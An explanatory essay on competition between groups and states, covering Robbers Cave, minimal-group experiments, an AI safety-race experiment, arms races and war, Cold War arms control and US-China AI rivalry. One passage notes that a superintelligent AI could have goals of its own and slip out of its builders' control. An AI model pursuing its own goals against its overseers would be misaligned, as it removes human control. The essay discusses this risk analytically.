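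*The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) adds details from interviews with former campers and staff. O. J. Harvey, who organised the 1954 camp, had picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. Adults ignored bullying and name-calling that an ordinary summer camp would have stopped. According to the 1961 book, one of the Eagles found the matches used to burn the flag, but Perry writes that the staff supplied them. She also cites the psychologist Michael Billig, who pointed out that the experimenters were a third group in Sherif's camps, and the most powerful one.

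An earlier camp, held in New York State in 1953, shows how much this third group mattered. Sherif and his colleagues let the boys make friends before dividing them into two teams, and then set the teams against each other. Both teams accused the staff of favouritism. Perry reports that some staff members pulled down a tent, hoping one team would blame the other, and that a boy found a notebook of observations about the groups. The boys came to blame the camp's management for the friction, and Sherif ended the study.

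According to a review in Australian Book Review, Perry concludes in her later book that these interventions made Robbers Cave a biased attempt to confirm Sherif's hypotheses rather than a test of them. The review overstates when it describes the 1953 study as suppressed, since the 1961 book mentions the study and explains why it ended.

The criticism weakens the claim that competition by itself produces hatred. The teams in 1953 also competed, but the boys directed much of their anger at the adults who had arranged the contest. Friendships between the teams may have limited the hostility between them, and so may the boys' suspicion that somebody was manipulating them. Robbers Cave shows that competition can turn ordinary boys into enemies when adults encourage it, but one camp cannot show how often this would happen without the adults' help.

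The boys' reconciliation is also a limited guide to AI races. Neither group could gain by refusing to help with a superordinate goal, because neither could reach it alone. But in the 2013 racing model, a team that cuts its precautions while the others are careful may win the whole prize. Shared tasks can reduce hostility, and the model's races are safer when enmity is lower, but Sherif never tested whether the boys would keep an agreement when they could gain by breaking it.

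Sherif had also united rival groups against a common enemy, at a camp in 1949. He decided against using this method in 1954 because he thought that uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run.

### Groups that exist only in name

The Rattlers and Eagles were competing for a prize, and each group had already spent a week together. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know whether people would favour their own group without a prize or time together. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues described the results in *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971). Billig is the psychologist who later counted three groups in Sherif's camps.

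In one experiment, 48 schoolboys looked at slides of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and said which they liked better. The researchers then told each boy that he belonged to the group that preferred one of the painters, but had assigned the boys to groups at random. The boys did not meet as groups or learn who else was in theirs. Psychologists call such groups minimal because membership involves nothing beyond the label.

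Each boy then awarded points, worth a fraction of a penny each, to pairs of other boys. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and he could not award anything to himself. For each pair he had to choose one column from a table like this one:

| Own group | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other group** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

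A chooser who wanted the most points for his own group, or the most for the two boys combined, would choose the right-hand column, which gives the boy in his group 19 points and has the highest total, 44. But that column leaves the boy in his group 6 points behind the boy in the other group. The left-hand column gives him only 7 points but puts him 6 ahead.

The boys tended to choose columns toward the left, giving up both points for their own group and joint gain to do better than the other group. Few chose the leftmost column, because most also gave some weight to fairness, which favours the middle column.

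The table gives a rough measure of this attitude. Each move to the left takes 1 point from the chooser's own group and 2 from the other group. Fairness aside, the move appeals only to people who dislike the other group gaining a point more than half as much as they like their own group gaining one. The 2013 model takes enmity as given, and Tajfel's result suggests that merely dividing people into groups can create a little of it.

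The enmity was mild, however. Every option gave something to both boys, so nobody had to harm an outsider. The stakes were tiny, and the boys had almost nothing except the group labels to guide their choices, so some may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use the labels. Others may have expected members of their own group to favour them in return, which would make their favouritism partly self-interested. The experiments are good evidence that people easily form factions, or tribes, meaning groups whose members favour one another over outsiders, but poor evidence about what a faction would risk to stop a rival. (Some researchers now use the word "tribes" for groups of AI agents.)

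### Do groups compete more than individuals?

Companies and governments make decisions as groups, but many economic experiments study individuals. Wildschut and colleagues examined whether this difference matters by combining the results of many earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003). In a typical experiment, some people play a prisoner's dilemma one against one, while others play it as small teams. The researchers then compare how often individuals and teams choose the competitive option.

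Across 130 comparisons, groups were more competitive than individuals by an average of 0.77 standard deviations, a fairly large effect by the usual standards of psychology. If competitiveness follows a bell curve, the average contest between groups is more competitive than about 78 percent of contests between individuals.

Wildschut and colleagues explain why groups compete more than individuals do by fear and greed. People trust a group less than they trust a single person, so they compete first to protect themselves. Group members can also encourage one another to go after the larger payoff, and each feels less responsible for the result.

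Four conditions shrink the difference:

- The experimenters make the opponent reciprocate, so that cooperation brings cooperation and competition brings competition.
- Group members make their choices separately instead of deciding together.
- The players cannot communicate freely.
- The conflict of interest is mild, so that competing gains little over cooperating.

Groups and individuals differ less in competitiveness when they cannot communicate. A likely reason is that individuals who can talk often reach an agreement and keep it, while groups benefit less from talking. Without communication, individuals become more competitive and so more like groups, which means that a smaller difference does not always show that groups have become more peaceful.

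Reciprocity has a more encouraging effect. When an opponent reciprocates, its reactions are predictable, so a group that fears exploitation has less to fear. A greedy group soon learns that it does not benefit from taking advantage. This supports agreements in which each side can see and respond to what the other does.

Most of these experiments involved small groups of students playing briefly for small sums. Leaders of companies and states have more to lose, and they answer to lawyers, shareholders or voters. But they also decide jointly, talk to their rivals and often have sharply conflicting interests, and no experimenter forces their opponents to reciprocate. Wildschut and colleagues found the largest differences between groups and individuals under these conditions, so experiments with individuals may well underestimate how competitive AI developers would be.

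### A race for technological supremacy

*To regulate or not* and related models predict when developers will take risks, but their players are simulated. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han put people into a similar race. They recruited 471 participants online. Many ran out of time or failed a comprehension test, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not say what the technology was.

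In each round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5. They also earned a small amount each round, which was 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan around a known final round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

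At the end of the race, the winner risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, and players who lost the race faced none.

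The expected length of a race was nine rounds. A player who made the same move every time could therefore expect to earn these amounts:

| Player's moves | Against a rival who always plays Safe | Against a rival who always plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

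At 10 percent, private and joint interests conflict little. A player does better by playing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does better by matching the rival, whether the rival plays Safe or Unsafe. For players limited to these two plans, the obstacle to mutual safety is distrust, as in one version of the two-company game.

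Players who can change their moves may also be tempted to play Unsafe just once. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, a player who makes one Unsafe move and then eight Safe ones wins by half a step, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. That player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

### What the players did

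Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured by offering a choice of six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onward, Unsafe moves made up 55.8 percent of the average player's choices at the 60 percent maximum and 56.4 percent at the 90 percent maximum.

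The researchers added the 10 percent condition later, after the first players had behaved differently from what their original model predicted. The Unsafe share in this condition was higher, at 64 percent. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the summary table and the test results both show the higher share. This is weak evidence that danger discourages recklessness, because the groups also differed in other ways. About 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent condition were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition and 43 percent in the 90 percent condition. In a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

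After finding little effect of risk, the researchers looked for patterns in how the races unfolded. They had not specified this exploratory analysis in advance, so its results are more likely to be flukes than those of a planned test. The clearest pattern was that players tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The coefficient in the fullest regression is 0.607, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of playing Unsafe by 1.83 (e^0.607). For a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have an even chance of playing Unsafe, the chance after an Unsafe move by the opponent would be about 65 percent.

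The size of this effect depends on the method. The researchers had planned in advance to use a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. With that method, the coefficient falls to 0.28, which multiplies the odds by only 1.33 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to each other. Even the fullest regression left most of the variation in players' choices unexplained.

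The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, although the paper's title features it. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead multiplied their odds of playing Unsafe by about 0.74, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out what players did in the first round. The pattern reverses for players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, with each step ahead going with about 1.19 times the odds of another Unsafe move. The experiment gives only limited support to the 2013 private-information model's prediction that weak teams will be less careful.

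These figures do not prove that one move caused the next, since both players were responding to everything earlier in the race. But if players did copy each other, copying would also spread safety, because Safe replies were more likely after an opponent's Safe move.

### Four ways to race

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players imitate those who earn more, as in *To regulate or not*. They kept the earlier model's three strategies, here called Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe (start with a Safe move, then copy the opponent), and added a fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with an Unsafe move and then copies the opponent.

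The model works in steps. One player compares earnings with another, and if the other strategy earns d units more, the first player switches to it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

β measures how strongly earnings affect imitation. At β = 0, a player switches with probability 1/2 regardless of earnings, and at high values players almost always copy whoever earns more. Occasionally a player picks a strategy at random, which keeps all four in use.

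When β is 2, a different strategy does best at each level of risk. At 10 percent, it is Always Unsafe, because the danger is too small to outweigh the extra speed. At 60 percent, it is starting Unsafe and then copying the rival, because a player can get half a step ahead of a Safe rival and then stop taking risks. At 90 percent, it is starting Safe and then copying. Always Safe is never the best strategy, because a player who makes a single early Unsafe move can beat it.

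The Conditionally Safe players succeed at 90 percent because they lose the race to rivals who always play Unsafe. They fall half a step behind in the first round and never catch up. Because they lose, they avoid any chance of a setback and keep their round-by-round earnings, which come to 16.6 units on average. If they had played Unsafe from the start, they would have tied and could have expected only 6.8 units.

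The model fits the players much less closely. With β at 2, it predicts almost no Unsafe moves at 90 percent, but the actual share was above half. The best fit has β at 0.01, where a player comparing two strategies has only a 62 percent chance of switching to the better one even if it earns 50 units more, so most of the behaviour is noise. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the four strategies after seeing the data, so the model is a possible explanation of the results and not a separate test of them.

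### Rivalry without a shared disaster

Every player had a rival, and the prize for winning was always the same. The experiment therefore shows how people behaved in a race, but it cannot show whether competition makes them less careful.

The players were also individuals who could not talk to each other. If the findings of Wildschut and colleagues apply here, teams that decided together might have played Unsafe more often. Real developers also have more than one competitor. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020) found in simulations that unsafe development spreads less when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. An experiment with isolated pairs cannot show this effect.

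The experiment differs most from a catastrophe in who suffered the setback. It struck only a player who had taken the risk and won or tied, so an opponent's recklessness never exposed anyone to it. A player who found the race too dangerous could avoid the setback by losing. In the 2013 model, a disaster hits careful teams too. If the setback had wiped out both players' earnings, then at a 90 percent chance of a setback, the Conditionally Safe player who came second to an always-Unsafe rival would have expected about 1.7 units instead of 16.6.

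## Arms races between states and the Cold War

Psychologists can run the same contest many times, but only for small prizes. States have competed for much higher stakes, and they have had enough arms races for researchers to count how many ended in war. In this section, catastrophe means a war between great powers, especially a nuclear one.

### Do arms races end in war?

According to an old maxim, whoever wants peace should prepare for war, because attacking a well-armed state risks heavy losses. The opposite view is that each side's preparations frighten the other, as in a security dilemma, until some dispute turns into a war.

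In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) compared 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to find how fast it was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so that a high score would mean both were arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race, but only 3 of the 71 without one.

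Diehl (1983), in a paper also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce this result. With his own measure and a revised list of disputes, he found little difference between the two groups, and about three quarters of the wars in his data began without an arms race. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried different combinations of earlier researchers' measures and lists and found a link between arms races and war every time. The table includes one of her tests, which applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes between major powers.

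| Count | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace's, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl's, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample's, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures are the most credible, because her result did not depend on one measure or one list. In her test, disputes were about three times as likely to end in war when they came after an arms race, though nearly three quarters of those disputes ended without war.

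### Why the counts differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an arms race. Wallace's index multiplies the growth rates of two countries' military spending, so two countries that each raise spending by 10 percent get the same score as a pair in which one raises it by 20 percent and the other by 5 percent. A high score could therefore reflect one country's buildup rather than a race.

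Wallace's choice of disputes also mattered, because he counted each pair of enemies in a world war separately. One of his cases was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when a world war was already under way. Ten pairs of countries drawn into the same war are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. But this way of counting cannot explain the whole link, because Sample removed the disputed pairs from the world wars and her results hardly changed.

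Diehl's data also contain few arms races. His results are in the same direction as Sample's, but with only 13 races, a gap as large as his would appear by chance about 30 percent of the time even if arms races made no difference. Timing may also have hidden part of the effect. Sample found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

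It is harder to tell whether the weapons caused the wars. A state that expects an attack buys weapons, so arms races and wars would occur together even if the weapons had no effect. A quarrel over a province could also lead two countries both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Nioutsikos, whose test cases include Greece and Turkey, points out that two countries can build up their forces at the same time without racing each other. Whether they are racing depends on their motives, which are hard to record in a dataset.

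Sample has tried to answer these objections. Her *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (1998) argues that leaders who see world politics as a struggle for power perceive a dispute differently and choose different policies when both sides are arming. Her *Anticipating War?* (2016) finds that states do prepare for wars they expect, but that in conflicts over territory they make their final preparations only after relations have deteriorated. This fits the theory that arms buildups are one of several steps from dispute to war, but it does not show how many wars would have happened without them.

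All these counts begin with disputes, so they miss any cases in which weapons deterred rivals from starting one. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) avoids this problem by following 161 countries over 75 years, whether or not they were in a dispute. When a country raised its military spending, its risk of armed conflict did not rise in the next few years. A 12 percent increase in spending was associated with a 2 percent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. The countries were in conflict in 26 percent of the years studied, so a 2 percent fall from that average would bring the likelihood to about 25.5 percent.

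This is only weak support for the old maxim. The fall came from civil conflicts, and the country-level data showed no clear effect on wars between states. Benmelech and Monteiro also found no significant effect on direct conflict between pairs of countries. They found a reduction only when they included indirect conflict, such as one country helping the other's enemies. They also measured total military spending, which can rise without an arms race. Higher spending did make wars deadlier, with a 12 percent increase in spending associated with 1.8 percent more battle deaths a year. Together, fewer conflicts and deadlier wars would leave the expected number of battle deaths about the same.

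The pattern may also have changed over time. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) found that buildups by both sides made war more likely in disputes between two major powers or two minor powers, but not in disputes between a major and a minor power. The pattern among major powers disappeared after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are one possible reason, and the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union is the main case for judging their effect.

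### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the Baruch Plan as the country's first formal proposal for international control of nuclear energy. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. It called for an international authority to control dangerous atomic work, license the rest and carry out inspections. An earlier American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, had deliberately avoided enforcement. Baruch added penalties for violations and wanted to stop UN members from using their veto to escape them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

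The American and Soviet governments disagreed about who should give something up first. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* explains that the American plan would have halted the Soviet nuclear programme while leaving the United States far ahead until the details were settled. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons, which only the United States had at the time. Each government wanted a sequence that left the other exposed, and neither could guarantee that it would keep its side of the bargain once the other had acted. Goodwill alone would not have solved this commitment problem.

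Moscow also had reason to value its veto. The Commission approved the plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Without the veto, a majority in a body with that membership could have imposed penalties on the Soviet Union at will. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet veto applied, and according to the Department of Energy it was a dead letter by early 1947.

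Neither side slowed its nuclear weapons work during the talks. The United States carried out a nuclear test seventeen days after Baruch's speech. A history from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the first bombs, describes the plant as running "full tilt" that year. The Soviet Union kept working on its own bomb and tested it in August 1949.

A fairer plan might also have failed. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but were not convinced that an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

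### Less time to think

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Moscow had assured Washington that it was sending only defensive weapons, so President Kennedy's advisers gave little weight to further assurances. They treated the day the missiles would be ready to fire as a deadline. Many at first favoured bombing the sites. Kennedy had six days to consider the choice in private, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not know the Americans had found the missiles. He settled on a naval blockade. His brother Robert later wrote that the decision would have been quite different, and far riskier, if they had been forced to make it in twenty-four hours.

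Once the crisis was public, events moved faster than the leaders could follow. On October 27 a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing. A long letter from Khrushchev offering a way to end the crisis had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy.

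The next day, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

By 1983 there was much less time to respond to an attack. A missile from the United States could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, and new American missiles due in West Germany that autumn could hit some Soviet targets in around ten minutes. Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. On September 1, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

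On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered it.

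Petrov did not have the authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have rejected a warning that ground radar did not confirm. But mistrust made a mistaken launch more likely. Officials who expected an attack were more willing to believe a warning of one, and leaders who feared losing their missiles on the ground had a reason to fire before anyone could check the warning.

### What the rivals agreed on

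The two governments remained enemies after the Cuban missile crisis, but they began to sign agreements. In June 1963 they set up the hotline, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. Both had just seen how dangerous slow messages could be, and the hotline didn't require either to give up weapons. Officials chose written messages over telephone calls to avoid misunderstandings and give each side time to think. Compliance was hardly an issue because operators could send test messages around the clock to confirm that the link worked, although a government could still lie over it.

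In the test ban signed that August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made a real concession by giving up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public alarm about radioactive fallout made the ban attractive, and all three could keep developing weapons through underground tests. Allowing underground tests also avoided the dispute that had blocked a complete ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than three. Each country could detect the forbidden tests from outside the testing country, using air samples, underwater microphones and satellites.

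In 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. The two rivals agreed to leave themselves open to attack because a country with a good shield might think it could strike first and survive the reply, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Both governments also doubted that a nationwide shield would work well enough to justify its cost. Satellites could detect the large radars and launchers that such a shield needed, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its work from them.

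This kind of checking had some success. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in a place where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

All three agreements differed from the Baruch Plan in ways that help explain their success. None required one side to accept a lasting disadvantage or admit foreign inspectors, and each country could watch for cheating with its own instruments. By 1972 the two arsenals were also roughly equal, so limits no longer preserved one side's lead.

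However, the rivals limited weapons they could observe and often competed harder on whatever was hidden from view. A companion agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then put several warheads on many of their missiles. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

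### Deterrence or luck?

The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. Those who credit deterrence for this argue that each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither could expect to gain from starting a war. Kennedy and Khrushchev accordingly both made concessions when war seemed close during the Cuban missile crisis, and their successors avoided another confrontation as dangerous. The only nuclear attacks, in August 1945, were on a country that had no nuclear weapons. On this reading, the Cold War supports the view that rivals of comparable strength can protect the world from each other.

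Others think the world was lucky. Deterrence depends on leaders knowing what is happening and controlling their own forces, but a captain had lost contact with Moscow, and sunlight had set off a satellite's missile warning. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues believe that governments have grown complacent, acting as if deterrence will last forever when it is almost certain to fail in the long run. That conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying above some minimum. If better safeguards reduce the yearly risk fast enough, the total risk can remain small however long the rivalry lasts.

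The outcome alone does little to settle the argument. Both countries had nuclear weapons for about 42 years before the Soviet Union broke up. If the chance of nuclear war was p in each year, the chance of avoiding it for the whole period was (1 − p)^42.

| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 42 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |

Suppose someone initially thought that a yearly nuclear war risk of 0.1 percent and one of 1 percent were equally likely. After 42 years of peace, that person should give the lower figure a probability of only 59 percent. Over a century, however, the lower risk adds up to about a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, and the higher to 63 percent. The peaceful outcome is good evidence only against very high risks, and even that inference is complicated because a nuclear war might have left few people to study the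 question.

Near misses provide more evidence than the final outcome, but they can also be interpreted in two ways. Petrov's caution could mean that a human safeguard worked, or that a different officer might have reported an attack. There is also no Cold War without nuclear weapons to use as a comparison. The two countries had other reasons to avoid fighting. Both remembered the Second World War, and neither claimed the other's land. Sample found that territorial disputes are much more likely than others to end in war.

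Deterrence and luck can both help explain why the Cold War did not become a nuclear war. Fear of retaliation probably made a deliberate attack very unlikely, but deterrence also involved keeping weapons ready to fire at short notice, which made accidents more dangerous.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Cold War agreements depended on objects a rival could count or detect from a distance. AI capability is much harder to observe. Rendall and colleagues note that even researchers' assessments of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could sincerely disagree about who is ahead. A secret cyberattack could also leave a country weaker than its leaders know.

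The superpowers also spent decades developing procedures for managing nuclear danger, and no similar procedures exist for AI more capable than people. Speed may make this worse. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for handing launch decisions to machines, and suggest that doing so might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation might make decisions more rational, but they also cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who argues that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

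The most fundamental difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligent AI is that the AI could have goals of its own. The winner of a nuclear arms race would at least have kept control of its weapons, whereas the first country to build a superintelligent system might lose control of it. Deterrence does not protect against this failure, because it works by threatening an opponent who would otherwise choose to attack.

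Other differences are more encouraging. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear race, and suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements or make binding commitments possible. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues also think joint research on AI safety could succeed where other proposals fail, because it would improve the chance that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to align it. Like the hotline, such research would not require either side to limit what it builds.

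## The United States and China

On November 16, 2026, the United States tightened its limits on the AI chips that Chinese companies can use. Three days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to the US government, agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI. The two governments are now discussing safety while still competing with each other. The possible catastrophes are a war between the two countries and humanity losing control of AI.

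### How far apart the rivals are

Chinese AI models are close behind American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates from test scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available models. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the real gap may be larger.

The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. China has plenty of electricity, but its main chipmaker, Huawei, produces far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

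American export controls are one reason for the shortage. The best chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies had got around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The November rule closes much of this loophole by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to foreign data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*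 (2026).

Such controls could make the race safer, since in the 2013 model a bigger lead allows the leader to take more care when capabilities are public. But the controls may increase enmity, and they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new curbs as one of the tests of a fragile détente.

American officials often talk about AI as something to win. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chinese officials have used different language. Before a summit in May 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety.

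### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They write that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States constructed and promoted the story of such a race almost entirely by themselves. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation and more government support, though some of them probably believe what they say about China.

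American governments have misjudged a rival in this way before. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, but American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour.

China's conduct is hard to interpret, however. A government racing in secret would also say little about it. China's shortage of computing power could mean that its leaders have other priorities, or that export controls have kept them from getting more. China's response to the H200 chip is slightly better evidence that it isn't racing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. A government determined to reach superintelligence as soon as possible would probably have bought every good chip it could get, so China seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers than about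 speed.

DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive spoke openly of building superintelligence. A company three months behind the leaders could overtake them if the leaders stopped, whatever Beijing intended. But Chinese developers may learn a lot from American models, in which case a slower American pace would slow them down too.

The United States has not raced consistently either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government bent on winning would hardly have loosened its chip controls repeatedly, as Washington has, for example by allowing sales of the H200. They worry most that talk of a race will start one. If Beijing comes to believe Washington is trying to gain permanent dominance, it may decide it has to race too. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University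 in Shanghai, describes the same security dilemma, in which both sides may become less secure the harder each seeks safety in a technological lead.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming military power, which an authoritarian government could use to make its rule permanent at home and perhaps everywhere else. He argued that if any country is going to have superintelligence, it should be a free one. A large lead would also give the United States time for safety work and let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

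Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a gentler version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure a lead, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

Another argument is that if the United States stopped and China continued, someone would still build the dangerous system, only a little later, and Washington would have less influence over how. If the American lead were three months, a six-month pause would put China ahead. This reasoning assumes only that China's developers are no more careful than America's, not that the American government is especially good. Bessent makes a more immediate version of the argument, that American companies need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against hackers using Chinese models in cyberattacks.

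### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that in an AI race, the United States would risk losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI.

The danger of losing is the weakest of these arguments against racing. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States, but China could also win if the United States doesn't race. The danger counts against racing only if American racing makes China try harder, turning a contest that might have stayed commercial into one for world dominance.

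The danger of war is harder to dismiss. One possible cause is fear that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or build a shield that stops every incoming missile. James Fearon doubts this, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. They also cite the scholar James Johnson, who warns that military AI trained on human data would inherit the biases of the people and states that made it.

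A war could start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which Beijing claims as Chinese territory. An AI race would make control of the island more valuable and both governments more suspicious in any crisis there. This concern has some historical support, because territorial disputes during past arms races were especially likely to end in war.

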